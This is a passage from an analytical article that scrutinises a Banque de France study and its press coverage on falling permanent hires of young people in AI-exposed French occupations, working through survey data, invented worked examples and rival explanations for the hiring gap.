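| Young people's hires a year, most exposed occupations | If 75,000 is the whole fall | If 75,000 is only the gap |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 265,000 | 360,000 |
| After the fall | 190,000 | 258,000 |
| Total fall | 75,000 | 102,000 |
| Fall at the least exposed occupations' rate (7.5%) | 20,000 | 27,000 |
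| Extra fall | 55,000 | 75,000 |

The difference affects how many of the missing hires could be due to AI. If 75,000 is the whole fall, about 20,000 of those hires would have been lost even if the exposed occupations had done no worse than the least exposed ones. AI could then account for at most about 55,000, assuming it caused the entire gap between the two groups and had no effect on the least exposed occupations. If 75,000 is only the gap, it already excludes the general weakness in hiring, and employers in the exposed occupations are making about 102,000 fewer hires a year in all.

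The published percentages fit both calculations equally well, so they don't show which one the researchers used. The press wording doesn't help much either. Le Monde Informatique writes that the occupations "record" fewer hires, which sounds like a count of the whole fall. Delacroix links to a report by the news channel BFM TV that presents the figure as the study's estimate of hires lost to AI's arrival. That sounds more like the gap, since economists who wanted to isolate AI's share would normally subtract the fall elsewhere.

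### What "a year" means

The words "a year" are ambiguous too. The figure could be the annual rate of the shortfall in March 2026 or its average over the three years and four months since ChatGPT's release. If the shortfall grew steadily from zero, the average would be half the final rate. An average of 75,000 would then mean a final rate of 150,000 missing hires a year, and both starting numbers would double, to about 530,000 and 720,000.

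The largest of these numbers, 720,000 hires a year, looks doubtful on a rough check. Loupia reports about 4.5 million employees in the most exposed occupations, using a ranking that may not match the October study's. If one in six of these employees is in their twenties, there are 750,000 young employees. A starting figure of 265,000 hires would then mean 35 hires a year for every 100 young employees, and 360,000 would mean 48. Both are believable for an age group that changes jobs often. A figure of 720,000 would mean 96, or nearly one new permanent job a year for every young employee.

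If 75,000 is the average yearly shortfall since November 2022, the total is 250,000 missing hires. If it is the yearly shortfall reached at the end of a steady decline, the total is nearer 125,000. Both totals count hires rather than people, because someone who fails a trial period in March and starts another permanent job in June accounts for two hires in the same year.

### From hires to headcount

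The number of hires can differ greatly from the number of jobs gained. In a hypothetical occupation, employers make 300 permanent hires of young people a year and 280 young people's contracts end, so the occupation gains 20 young employees a year. Hires then fall by 28.3% and endings by 23%, as they did in the most exposed occupations.

| Invented occupation | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
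| Hires a year | 300 | 215 | −85 |
| Contract endings a year | 280 | 215 | −65 |
| Yearly change in headcount | +20 | 0 | −20 |

The occupation now has 85 fewer openings a year, but it has not shrunk, and its headcount is the same every December. The only jobs missing are the 20 a year that it used to add.

If the same ratio held for the real occupations, 75,000 fewer hires would correspond to about 18,000 fewer jobs added each year. But the ratio depends heavily on the starting numbers, which are made up.

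Whatever the starting numbers, these percentages nearly always make the balance between hires and endings worse:

change in yearly growth = (0.23 × endings at the start) − (0.283 × hires at the start)

The result is negative unless endings exceeded hires by more than 23% to begin with. So the percentages suggest that the exposed occupations are adding fewer young employees than they used to, or losing more.

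When an employee turns 30, the number of young employees falls by one, although no contract ends. Suppose the invented occupation employs 900 people aged 21 to 29, spread evenly by age. About 100 of them turn 30 each year. If 20 people already working there turn 21 each year, birthdays reduce the young group by about 80 a year. With 215 hires and 215 contract endings a year, the number of young employees would still fall by about 80.

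For the same reason, employers have to hire more young people than they lose to keep the number of young employees steady. Endings therefore probably did not exceed hires by 23% in late 2022, unless the exposed occupations were already losing young staff quickly.

### Fewer hires, fewer jobs, jobs destroyed by AI

The coverage conflates three claims: that employers are hiring fewer young people, that there are fewer jobs, and that AI has destroyed jobs. The records of hires directly support only the first claim. Showing that there are fewer jobs requires counting employees, and the central bank found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Showing that AI destroyed jobs requires evidence that the number of jobs fell and a good reason to attribute the fall to AI.

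The French abbreviation CDI means a permanent contract, and journalists also use it as shorthand for a permanent hire. Le Monde Informatique's article correctly describes 75,000 fewer hires, but its headline shortens this to "75 000 CDI en moins par an" (75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year). A reader could take that to mean that the number of people on permanent contracts falls by 75,000 every year. In the invented occupation, the same mistake would be to report 85 lost jobs a year when headcount is constant.

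The 75,000 figure measures a fall in yearly hires, so Rahmoune's headline that AI "destroyed" 75,000 contracts a year is wrong whether or not AI caused the fall. If employers were terminating existing contracts on that scale, one would expect more contracts to be ending, but endings among young people in the most exposed occupations fell by 23%. Even if dismissals rose within that total, the 75,000 figure would not include them.

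Delacroix's article has problems beyond its headline about stolen jobs. Delacroix describes a yearly loss of 75,000 permanent contracts and says the Banque de France established a direct link between the use of AI tools and the fall in recruitment, but the finding on hires is about exposure to AI, not use. Delacroix also attributes the data to Pôle emploi, the former name of France Travail. The data on hires and contract endings come from Dares, as Actu Alt Plus explains.

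Delacroix also writes that senior staff are replacing juniors. Delacroix's evidence is an article about recruitment in IT, and the study's figures give this little support. If firms across the exposed occupations were replacing beginners with experienced people on a large scale, hires of older people there should have grown faster than in the least exposed occupations. Instead, they lagged by 3.8 points. Some firms may well be making this swap, but not enough to outweigh whatever else is holding back the hiring of older people.

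The claim in Journal du Net that AI replaces remote workers first also confuses hires with existing jobs. To test it, researchers would have to compare how often remote and office-based employees in the same occupation lose their jobs. The word "first" also implies that other workers will follow, but the percentages don't measure the order in which workers are replaced.

Actu Alt Plus, a small news site, comes closest to the findings. Its article of 11 November describes fewer openings for beginners while existing staff stay in their jobs. One of its summaries is easy to misread, however, because it states that for every 100 permanent contracts young people signed in late 2022, 72 "remain" in the most exposed occupations and 92 in the least exposed. These figures compare the number of new contracts signed in March 2026 with the number signed in November 2022. They do not measure how many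 of the original contracts are still running.

### Who loses when openings shrink

When openings disappear but headcount doesn't fall, people looking for a first job are hurt most. Having fewer vacancies also makes it harder for existing employees to leave a bad manager or get a raise by changing employer, but they still have a salary while they wait, unlike a 22-year-old who has just finished an accounting course and has no job yet.

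How many newcomers miss out depends on who used to fill the openings. In the invented occupation, there are 65 fewer endings a year. If all 65 young people would have moved to another employer in the occupation, 65 of the 85 missing hires are moves that didn't happen, and newcomers have lost only 20 places. If they would instead have left the occupation, perhaps to retrain or move abroad, each would have left a place for someone from outside, and newcomers have lost all 85.

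The truth is presumably somewhere between the two, since young people do both. So 75,000 probably overestimates how many young people miss out on a first permanent job each year. A better estimate would require distinguishing between recruits who came from another permanent job and those who did not. Researchers could do this with the monthly returns if they can follow the same person from one employer to the next.

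The drop in hiring may also affect women more than men, since women hold almost 63% of the most exposed jobs, according to Loupia. If women made up the same share of young recruits, they would account for about 47,000 of the 75,000 missing hires. The real share could be quite different, because many of the women in these jobs started as secretaries decades ago, and recent recruits may be a more even mix.

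In France, dismissed employees can usually claim unemployment benefit, but people who have never worked cannot. Most people under 25 also do not qualify for the main minimum-income benefit, the RSA (*revenu de solidarité active*). Many first-time jobseekers therefore depend on their parents, which is much easier if their parents have money and live near a city with jobs.

Young people can also look for other kinds of work. Delacroix describes some taking a series of internships and freelance jobs, or turning to health care, education and personal services, though the article gives no numbers for these. Actu Alt Plus lists nurses, childminders and public-works labourers among the least exposed occupations. But a business graduate would need several more years of study to become a nurse, and permanent hires of young people in the least exposed occupations have also fallen.

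## How firms that use AI intensively compare with others

According to Le Monde Informatique, the researchers combined payroll records with a Banque de France survey on firms' use of AI to see whether heavy use goes with a smaller workforce. Payroll records alone do not show what each firm does with AI.

The article does not name the survey, but it is almost certainly the one described in *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026). The central bank carried out that survey just as the study's records end. Firms could describe their own use of AI as "intensive", the word used in the blog post's summary.

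### The survey of early 2026

Between 25 February and 3 April 2026, the Banque de France put questions about AI to roughly 7,000 firms that take part in its monthly business survey. The results cover firms with at least 20 employees in manufacturing, construction and market services such as transport, hotels, software and consulting. Genre and Parpais weighted the answers to represent all firms of this size in these sectors, which make up about half of the French economy.

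The other half, which the survey does not cover, includes every firm with fewer than 20 employees and all banks, insurers, wholesalers and retailers, some of which are large employers of office staff. A bank's back office and a three-person accountancy practice both employ people in the most exposed occupations, so part of the fall in young people's hires probably happened at firms outside the survey.

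Firms answered separately for generative AI and for other kinds of AI, such as speech recognition and machine learning. Overall, 67% of firms used generative AI, ranging from 64% of those with 20 to 49 employees to 83% of those with 1,000 or more. Only about a third used the other kinds, and their use varied much more with firm size, from 31% of the smallest firms to 60% of the largest. Genre and Parpais point out that employees can just open a chatbot, whereas the other kinds often need well-organized data and specialist staff.

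Most firms that have adopted generative AI use it for fairly simple work. Among adopters, 85% use tools that write text, and a quarter use more specialized ones, such as coding tools and AI agents (software that carries out a series of steps by itself). When asked where they use AI most, 74% named a support function, such as sales, administration, accounting or human resources, while only 14% named production.

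### What counts as intensive use

For each technology, firms chose one of five answers: intensive use, limited use, experimental use, no use yet but plans to start by the end of 2026, or no use. The published questionnaire does not define these terms. One manager might answer "intensive" because every employee has a chatbot licence, while another, whose firm has reorganized its customer service around AI, might answer "limited" after hearing what a competitor does. Such answers put firms in the wrong group and make any real difference between intensive users and other firms look smaller.

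Genre and Parpais give figures for intensive use of generative AI only by industry. The share of firms using it intensively was 33% in information and communication, which includes software companies, and 17% in professional, scientific and technical activities, such as consulting. It averaged 6% in manufacturing but reached 14% among makers of transport equipment. Use was also more limited in industries that rely on physical work, so the share across all the surveyed industries is probably around one in ten.

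Comparing intensive AI users with other firms regardless of industry would mean comparing many software companies and consultancies with many builders and hotels. If demand for software weakened after 2022, employment at intensive users would be lower even if AI had no effect on it. Comparing firms within the same industry would avoid this problem, but each comparison would include fewer intensive users.

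Most of the "other firms" also use AI. In information and communication, 91 firms in 100 use generative AI and 33 use it intensively, so 58 of the remaining 67 use it to some extent. The study therefore largely compares heavy use with light use. If even light use leads firms to hire fewer junior staff, such as translators, the effect will appear in both groups and the comparison will miss part of it.

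### Two adoption rates for France

*An AI Adoption Gap Among French Firms?* (Mouabbi and Stumpner, 2026), published on the Banque de France's blog in May, gives a much lower figure for French adoption. It reports that 23% of French firms made moderate or significant use of AI, compared with 39% across twelve euro-area countries. The share was 46% in Germany, 44% in Spain and 27% in Italy. The data came from a European Central Bank survey of 4,968 firms, 625 of them French, in the last quarter of 2025.

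The 67% figure includes firms that are only experimenting, while the 23% figure leaves out firms that use AI infrequently. The European survey also covers shops, wholesalers and firms with fewer than ten employees. Genre and Parpais found adoption rates by firm size very similar to those in the European survey, so the two surveys probably differ mainly in how much use counts as adoption. That difference also explains how DG Trésor could call adoption modest in June when two-thirds of the larger firms had some generative AI.

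Neither figure measures the share of intensive users. A firm that would answer "moderate" in the European survey might choose "limited" in the French one, which has no "moderate" option.

The gap between France and its neighbours is harder to explain, because firms in all twelve countries answered the same questions. If the 625 French firms were a simple random sample, the margin of error on their 23% would be only about three points either way. Mouabbi and Stumpner found that France lagged in every size group and in services, trade, industry and construction. The gap was widest among firms with more than 250 employees, where 22% in France reported moderate or significant use, against 46% in the euro area. French firms cited a lack of skills slightly less often than others, and data, privacy and ethical concerns slightly more often.

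Managers in different countries may also interpret "moderate" differently. In 2026 the central banks of the G7 countries began to harmonize their AI surveys, and Genre and Parpais expect a comparison of Germany, Spain, France and Italy by the end of the year. If French firms really do use AI less, any effects on employment may appear later in France than in Germany or Spain.

### What firms report and expect

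The French survey also included questions about AI's effects over the previous three years, almost the same period as the study of hires. Among firms using generative AI, 31% reported higher productivity, which the questionnaire defined as sales per employee. The share of firms reporting that AI had raised their investment was 15 percentage points higher than the share reporting that AI had reduced it.

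The share of firms reporting that AI had reduced their workforce was only 2 points higher than the share reporting that it had increased it. This difference, which economists call a net balance, would be the same whether each firm reporting a reduction had lost one employee or a hundred, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 2% of jobs.

The question was about the number of employees, so a manager whose firm's hires and departures had fallen by the same amount could truthfully answer "little or no change". Managers also had to judge how many people they would have employed without AI, which is hard to know even for their own firm.

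Firms expect larger effects over the next three years. Among those that use AI or plan to start in 2026, 60% expect productivity to rise and 21% expect AI to reduce their workforce, nearly all of them moderately. The net balance for employment is 14 points, so about 7% expect AI to increase their workforce. These forecasts deserve some scepticism, because 17% of firms expect a significant productivity gain but only 6% of those using generative AI had seen one in the previous three years.

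Mouabbi and Stumpner's results on expected employment seem to point the other way. In manufacturing and services, firms that used AI more tended to expect faster employment growth over the next year, but in construction and trade there was no clear relationship. Mouabbi and Stumpner compared firms in the same sector and country and controlled for firm size, but had to leave out large firms because the data did not identify their sector.

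The two sets of expectations can both be right, because the European question is about how many people a firm expects to employ, for whatever reason, while the French one is only about AI's contribution. For example, a growing software company that uses AI heavily might plan to increase its staff by 10% and believe that it would have needed a 15% increase without AI. In the European data, it would appear as a firm that expects to grow. In the French survey, its manager would report that AI reduces the number of employees.

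### The result on total employment

Total employment at firms that report using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms, according to the summary of the Banque de France post. This result relies on records of how many people firms employ, so it does not depend on managers' judgement of AI's effects. The summary does not include an estimate, a margin of error or the number of firms compared.

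It does not give the period or the method either. The researchers probably compared changes in employment rather than the number of employees on a single date, because a large firm has more employees than a small one whatever software it uses. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other over the same period. If employment had grown by 4% at intensive users and 5% at other firms, the result would be −1 percentage point.

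If the researchers measured the change from November 2022, many firms that answered "intensive" in early 2026 would have used little or no generative AI for much of the period, which would make any effect of heavy use look smaller. A better comparison would start when each firm began to use AI intensively, but the questionnaire had no question about that date. Firms that had closed by early 2026 could not answer, so the survey cannot show whether competition from heavy users drove any of them out of business.

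### What "does not differ significantly" can rule out

An example with invented numbers shows how to read a result like this. Suppose that 600 of 7,000 firms use AI intensively. Suppose also that employment growth varies a lot from firm to firm, with a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 25 percentage points. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' average growth would be:

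1.96 × 25 × √(1/600 + 1/6,400) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

If employment had grown by 0.5 percentage points less at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms, the plausible range would run from −2.6 to +1.6 points. The difference would not be statistically significant, because the range includes zero. But the range also includes a shortfall of 2.6 points, which would be 26,000 jobs if the intensive users had a million employees in total.

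The same range would rule out a shortfall of 10%. A comparison this precise would very probably have detected it if firms that use AI intensively had replaced a tenth of their staff while otherwise similar firms kept theirs. With only 200 intensive users, the margin would grow to about 3.5 points. The real margin depends on how many intensive users the researchers matched to the records and how much their employment varied, so the looser French wording of the post's summary is about as much as readers can safely conclude.

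### How fewer hires can disappear in a firm's total

The fall in young people's hires is large in percentage terms but affects a small part of a firm's workforce. According to Loupia's figures, about one in six French employees works in the most exposed occupations. A hypothetical firm with 6,000 employees and the same mix of jobs would have 1,000 people in these occupations. Each year, it might make 60 permanent hires of people in their twenties for these jobs, while 56 such contracts end.

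If hires fall by 28.3% and endings by 23%, as they did in the most exposed occupations, the firm makes about 17 fewer hires a year and has about 13 fewer endings. Its headcount ends each year about four lower than it otherwise would have. The table shows the effect after three years, including for a firm with half its staff in these occupations, as a consultancy might have.

| Invented firm with 6,000 employees | Fewer employees after three years | Share of workforce |
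|---|---|---|
| One-sixth most exposed, hires and endings both fall | 12 | 0.2% |
| One-sixth most exposed, only hires fall | 51 | 0.8% |
| Half most exposed, hires and endings both fall | 37 | 0.6% |
| Half most exposed, only hires fall | 153 | 2.5% |

Only the last of these shortfalls exceeds the 2.1-point margin in the earlier example, and it assumes that endings stayed the same, when in fact they fell. The example also exaggerates the likely difference between the groups, because it assumes that the whole fall in hires happened at once, that AI caused all of it, and that only intensive users cut back. On these numbers, one would expect no clear difference in total employment even if AI had caused the entire fall in young people's hires.

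Other recruitment can make the effect even harder to see in total employment, which counts all employees equally. A firm that saves the salaries of two marketing assistants might spend the money on a salesperson or an experienced engineer to run its new software. Hires of older people in the most exposed occupations have lagged slightly behind those in the least exposed, so hiring that offsets the lack of young recruits probably happens mainly in other jobs.

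Employees who turn 30 no longer count as young but stay in the firm's total. The number of young people at a firm can therefore shrink for several years without total employment falling.

### Firms that were already growing

Firms choose whether to use AI, and those that use it heavily may differ from the rest in other ways that affect employment. Suppose that AI reduces employment at these firms by 3%, but that their employment would otherwise have grown by three percentage points more than at other firms because they had more orders and more money to spend on technology. A simple comparison would show almost no difference between the two groups.

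The bias can also go the other way, if struggling firms turn to AI just as they cut jobs. Older French evidence suggests the first case is more common. Mouabbi and Stumpner summarize work from 2025 by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who used an Insee survey to study French firms between 2018 and 2020. They found that firms adopting AI were larger and more productive than others, were concentrated in IT and scientific activities, and tended to have faster employment growth.

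Those firms adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, when it usually took more specialist skill and better data than using a chatbot does. The 67% of firms that now use generative AI must be a less select group. But intensive users are still most common in the same kinds of industry as the earlier adopters, so they may well have been growing faster than average before 2022.

If employment at the firms that now use AI intensively was growing faster than at other firms before ChatGPT's release, the absence of a clear difference since then would be less reassuring, because it could mean that their growth had slowed to the pace of everyone else's. The older study cannot show whether this happened, because it covers a different technology and includes light users of it. Tracing employment at today's intensive users back to 2019 would show whether they were already growing faster. The workforce records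 used for the hiring figures start early enough to do this.

Matching each intensive user with a firm of similar size, industry and past growth would also help, but it would not remove the problem. Two firms with the same history can have very different prospects, and managers know things about next year's orders that payroll records don't show. Mouabbi and Stumpner similarly warn that their own results are purely descriptive.

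### Effects on firms that do not use AI

Mouabbi and Stumpner also summarize a 2026 study by Aldasoro and colleagues of more than 12,000 firms across the European Union. The study found that adopting AI raised firms' productivity and employment. Mouabbi and Stumpner caution that this may not mean AI creates jobs overall, because adopters might expand at the expense of firms that do not adopt it.

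Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can make AI look good for employment even when total employment falls. For example, two translation agencies might have 50 employees each. If one adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins clients from the other, it might grow to 60 employees while the other shrinks to 35. The adopter would have grown by 20% and its rival would have shrunk by 30%, but together they would employ five fewer people than before.

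Suppliers can also lose jobs when their customers start to use AI. If an exporter translates its brochures with a chatbot instead of paying an agency, the exporter's headcount stays the same, but the agency needs fewer translators. If the agency doesn't use AI, its lost jobs would appear as losses among non-users in a comparison of AI users with other firms. The drop in its hiring of young translators would still appear in the figures for exposed occupations.

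Comparing young people's hires in exposed occupations at firms that use AI intensively and at other firms would be more informative than comparing total employment. The researchers should be able to do this by linking the survey to the workforce records. If hires fell much more steeply at intensive users than at similar firms in the same industry, that would suggest that AI use contributed to the fall. If they fell equally at both, the cause would more likely be something that affected all these employers, such as weak demand for office work or customers using AI themselves.

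## Whether generative AI caused the difference

In the summary of their Banque de France post, Bergeaud and colleagues describe the first changes they observed without saying what caused them. Le Monde Informatique is also cautious, writing that they set out to measure AI's "potential" effects. Six months earlier, one of the five authors had told members of parliament why it is hard to establish a cause with this kind of research.

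At a hearing of the French National Assembly's social affairs committee on 8 April 2026, Simon Bunel said that studies of what has already happened, including his own, have two limits (Assemblée nationale, *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi*, 2026). They lag behind the technology, and researchers have to separate AI's effects from those of other events at about the same time, such as the Covid crisis.

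The October study has both limits. Its published comparisons between younger and older recruits, and between firms that use AI intensively and other firms, help with the second limit, but neither is enough to rule out the other explanations.

### The comparison as an equation

The exposure gap is a simple difference-in-differences. Economists usually make this kind of comparison with a regression, which can use every month and every occupation instead of two months and two groups. A standard version would be:

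log H(o,a,t) = α(o,a) + γ(a,t) + β(a,t) × E(o) + ε(o,a,t)

- **H(o,a,t)** is the number of hires in occupation *o*, age group *a* and month *t*. Taking the logarithm means that a fall from 1,000 to 900 counts the same as a fall from 100 to 90.
- **α(o,a)** is a constant for each occupation and age group. It allows for the fact that firms always hire more young secretaries than young actuaries.
- **γ(a,t)** covers whatever changes hiring in an age group by the same percentage in every occupation in a given month, such as a general slowdown.
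- **E(o)** is the occupation's exposure score, which stays the same throughout.
- **β(a,t)** measures how much more hires have changed in exposed occupations than in others since a base month, here November 2022.
- **ε(o,a,t)** is everything else.

With only two groups, E is 1 for the most exposed occupations and 0 for the least exposed. The published percentages then give, for young people in March 2026:

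β = log(0.717) − log(0.925) ≈ −0.255

This is the same 22.5% relative shortfall as before, because e^(−0.255) is about 0.775.

β can be interpreted as the effect of AI only if hires in the two groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, but if the groups moved together before its release, β should stay close to zero from 2019 to late 2022. If β had been falling by even 0.005 a month before the release, the same drift over the next 40 months would add up to −0.2, or most of the gap.

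The assumption can also fail if the two groups affect each other. Suppose 10 young people who would have become office assistants take jobs as childminders instead. Hires fall by 10 in one group and rise by 10 in the other, so the measured difference is 20 even though only 10 people took a different job.

Adding a term, δ(o,t), to the equation would remove anything that affects an occupation equally at every age. The regression would then compare, say, young accountants with older accountants in the same month. This is a stricter test than comparing accountants with roofers, but it would miss any effect of AI that falls equally on accountants of all ages.

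### The hiring boom of 2022

French employers hired heavily in 2022, partly because so many employees were leaving. Dares counted a record of nearly 520,000 resignations a quarter in late 2021 and early 2022. Employers had to replace many of those who left, so some of the fall in hires since then may be a return to normal.

A boom could explain the exposure gap only if it was stronger in the exposed occupations. This is plausible, because many firms moved sales and administration online during the pandemic and needed office staff to run them. The invented figures below show how much this difference could matter.

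| Young people's hires (invented index) | 2019 | November 2022 | March 2026 | Change since November 2022 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed | 100 | 125 | 90 | −28% | −10% |
| Least exposed | 100 | 108 | 100 | −7% | 0% |

The changes since November 2022 are close to the published ones, but starting the comparison in 2019 halves the gap. The study's records go back that far, so the researchers could make the same comparison with real figures.

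The end of the boom would also explain why contract endings fell, because people resign less when there are fewer vacancies. It could even produce a larger gap among the young, since employers take more chances on beginners when applicants are scarce. This makes it the most serious alternative explanation to AI. But its effect should stop growing once hiring is back to normal, so if the gap was still widening in 2025 and 2026, the end of the boom would be a poor explanation for the later widening.

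### Interest rates and weak demand

Between July 2022 and September 2023, the European Central Bank raised its deposit rate from −0.5% to 4%. Higher interest rates hurt technology start-ups, which often depend on investors' money, and the consultancies that work for them. If higher rates caused the exposure gap, hires should have fallen mainly in technology and business services, and much less among, for example, accountants in food manufacturing.

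Higher rates also hurt the building industry, because fewer people can afford a mortgage. Bricklayers and roofers do physical work on site, so they should be near the bottom of the exposure ranking. Higher rates therefore probably reduced hiring at both ends of the ranking, and it isn't obvious which end they affected more. The bank had also cut the rate to 2% by June 2025. Hiring takes time to respond, but if high rates were the main cause, the gap should have begun to narrow by March 2026.

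Demand can be weak for other reasons, but output usually falls when it is. In its March 2026 economic outlook, Insee (2026) reported that employment in computer programming had turned down over the previous two years in both France and the United States, while value added, a measure of output, was rising. The downturn in employment appeared to be concentrated among young people entering the industry.

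This is some of the best French evidence against weak demand as the explanation, since customers were evidently still buying. It is consistent with an effect of AI, which lets fewer programmers produce more. It is also consistent with firms having hired too many beginners in 2022, because they could then grow for a while without hiring more as those beginners improved. The evidence covers only the programming industry, and there is no equivalent measure of output for secretarial work because secretaries, like accountants, work in nearly every industry.

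Employers' own explanations don't settle whether AI caused the difference. Bunel told the committee that AI can be a good excuse for a struggling firm that wants to cut jobs. DG Trésor likewise noted that the first layoffs blamed on AI were concentrated in exposed sectors such as finance and IT, but that AI was sometimes a pretext. Arquié noted that technology companies benefit from claims that their products will destroy jobs, because such claims suggest that the products work. Counts of hires have the advantage of not relying on anyone's explanation.

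### Apprenticeship subsidies

In July 2020 the French government began paying employers up to €8,000 towards the first year of an apprenticeship, including for apprentices studying for a master's degree. The number of new apprenticeship contracts more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, to over 800,000 a year. Much of the growth was in higher education, where apprentices often do office work. A firm that could get a subsidized marketing apprentice had less reason to give a marketing graduate a permanent job.

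Apprenticeships are generally open to people aged 16 to 29, so subsidies for them could reduce permanent hires in almost exactly the age group where the study found a large gap, while barely affecting older recruits.

The timing fits less well, because most of the growth in apprenticeships came before ChatGPT. If apprentices were replacing permanent recruits, hires in the exposed occupations should already have been falling behind in 2021 and 2022. The government then cut the maximum subsidy to €6,000 in January 2023. In February 2025 it cut the maximum again, to €5,000 for firms with fewer than 250 employees and €2,000 for most larger ones. These cuts made apprentices more expensive, which should have encouraged firms to hire graduates instead.

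This objection could be answered if the records count an apprentice as a new permanent hire when the firm keeps them on. The apprenticeship boom would then have raised permanent hires in 2022 and the years just after, and later cuts in the subsidy would reduce them with a delay of a year or two. Comparing exposed occupations that have many apprentices with those that have few would show whether this happened.

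### More graduates in exposed fields

An increase in graduates can't by itself explain a 28% fall in the number of hires. If universities and business schools produce more accountants and marketers than before, each graduate will find it harder to get a job, but employers should not hire fewer people as a result. With the same number of vacancies, hires stay the same and more applicants are turned down. If the competition lowers starting pay, hires may even rise.

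The size of the age group doesn't explain the fall either. French births were somewhat higher in the early 2000s than in the mid-1990s, so there were slightly more people aged 21 to 29 in 2026 than in 2022.

Hires could also fall if young people stay in education longer, since a 22-year-old who stays on for a master's degree does not start a permanent job that year. In that case, hires would fall sharply at ages 21 and 22 and change very little at 27 or 28. A single figure for the whole age group hides this difference.

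### Remote work and offshoring

Journal du Net claims that the study revealed a direct link between work moving onto screens, the deployment of AI and a decline in recruitment. Moving work onto screens could reduce recruitment even without AI. A firm that has learned to run its accounts department remotely can hire an accountant in Morocco or Portugal instead of Lyon. Remote work also makes beginners harder to train, because they learn a good deal by watching colleagues and asking them questions. A firm whose staff work from home may therefore prefer experienced workers.

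Both changes would mainly reduce hiring in exposed occupations, since people can do much of that work from home. Difficulties with training would affect the young most. Offshoring would normally affect experienced staff as well, since a firm that moves its accounts department abroad needs few of its accounts staff in France. Closing whole departments would have raised the number of contract endings, which fell. But a firm could avoid dismissals by moving each post abroad when its holder left, and French employment law gives it a reason to do so. In the records, this slower offshoring would look much like the effect of AI.

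The clearest test is to exclude occupations that people can do remotely and see whether a gap remains. Kaohoon International's *Shifting in Job Market* describes such a check on American data. Young people's employment in exposed jobs still fell when researchers excluded remote-friendly jobs, jobs sensitive to outsourcing, and technology firms. French firms may use offshoring differently, so the same check on French hires would be worthwhile.

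### When the gap opened

In the United States, online job advertisements for software developers peaked in the first half of 2022, around the time the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March. They had already fallen well below that peak when ChatGPT was released in November, so at least that part of the American slowdown had another cause.

Kaohoon International reports that young workers' employment in the United States began to fall in late 2022. That timing seems to fit the AI explanation better, but the fall could have come from hiring decisions made in the spring, because employment responds to such decisions with a delay. A firm that stops advertising jobs may still be taking on people it has already chosen, and its number of young employees will fall only when leavers outnumber recruits.

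The same problem could affect the French figures. If hires in exposed occupations were already falling in the summer of 2022, a comparison that starts in November would include the rest of that decline. Monthly values of β for all of 2022 would show whether this happened. Insee's figures for programming suggest a later turning point, around early 2024. That timing is difficult to attribute to interest rates, which began rising in 2022, and fits better with firms adopting AI tools gradually.

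The gap opened gradually, which makes AI a more plausible cause but also weakens the test. If the gap had opened suddenly in one month, researchers could look for whatever else happened that month. Because it widened over three years, many other changes could also have contributed.

### Comparisons within the same firm

Comparing occupations within a single employer can rule out several rival explanations at once. Suppose a company hires fewer young accountants but as many young warehouse workers as before. Expensive credit or a general shortage of orders would discourage the company from hiring either, so the difference must have something to do with the jobs.

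Kaohoon International reports a decline of 12 log points (about 11%) in American data for young workers in highly exposed jobs, after researchers allowed for shocks to firms or industries. Weak demand at particular firms is therefore unlikely to explain the whole American pattern.

This test would not rule out apprenticeship subsidies or offshoring as explanations, because both affect some jobs within a firm more than others. It also would not rule out a slump in one kind of work, such as when a company cuts its advertising budget while its warehouse stays busy.

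Other research compares firms before and after they adopt AI. AI World summarizes an American study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who identified adopters by their job advertisements for staff to integrate AI into the business. Junior hiring at these firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. The split between juniors and seniors fits an AI explanation well, but few firms could have reorganized their work around ChatGPT by early 2023. Firms that wanted AI specialists may also have recruited most freely during the boom, in which case their junior hiring would have slowed anyway.

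### How large an effect AI could have had by 2026

At the April hearing, Baquero said people first used generative AI privately and then brought it to work on their own initiative, often without their employer's supervision. Real productivity gains require an organization to deploy the tools throughout its work, and this had happened only to a very limited extent. It may seem odd that such a modest change could reduce young people's hires by a fifth.

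A small saving in labour can cause a much larger percentage fall in hires, because employers hire few people each year compared with the number they employ. Suppose an occupation has 100 employees, 15 of whom leave each year, and employers normally replace them all. If AI lets employers manage with 97, they hire 12 people that year instead of 15, so a 3% labour saving cuts hires by 20%.

A fall in hires that lasts into the next year is harder to attribute to AI. If employers still want 97 people, they have to replace nearly 15 leavers again, so hires return almost to their original level. To keep hires 20% lower, AI would have to save about another 3% of labour every year, or fewer people would have to leave. Fewer young people are leaving, which reduces the required saving, but a lasting fall in hires still requires more than a single improvement.

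Employers may also stop hiring because of savings they expect but have not yet made. At the hearing, Christophe Mongardien, a member of parliament who used to work for an IT company, said that in 2025 the company had planned for a 25% productivity gain without hiring anyone. If such gains don't arrive, firms will eventually have to hire again, and part of the fall in hires will prove temporary.

### Why beginners might be affected first

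Arquié told the committee that emerging data, though contested, seemed to show AI affecting young people's employment first. Arquié said a firm naturally starts by limiting hires when a technology is still immature. French redundancy rules help to explain why, because leaving a vacancy unfilled avoids them, costs almost nothing and is easy to reverse. An employer can legally make someone redundant because of technological change, but must look for another post for them within the company, give notice and usually pay compensation. A firm with at least 50 employees that makes ten or more people redundant within 30 days must also draw up a formal plan to protect jobs.

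Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive still. Suppose a firm expects to gain €30,000 over several years from a new assistant if AI never takes over the work, and to lose €20,000 in training and dismissal costs if it does. The firm will know which is true in a year. If it waits, it gives up €5,000 of the potential gain but avoids any loss. With *p* as the probability that AI takes over the work:

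expected gain from hiring now = 30,000 × (1 − *p*) − 20,000 × *p*

expected gain from waiting = 25,000 × (1 − *p*)

If there is a 30% chance that AI will eventually do the job, hiring now is worth €15,000 on average and waiting is worth €17,500. The firm therefore waits, even though AI will probably never do the job and hiring would probably be profitable. In this example, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance is above 20%.

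A rise in young people's fixed-term hires in exposed occupations would support this explanation, although nervousness about the economy could produce the same shift.

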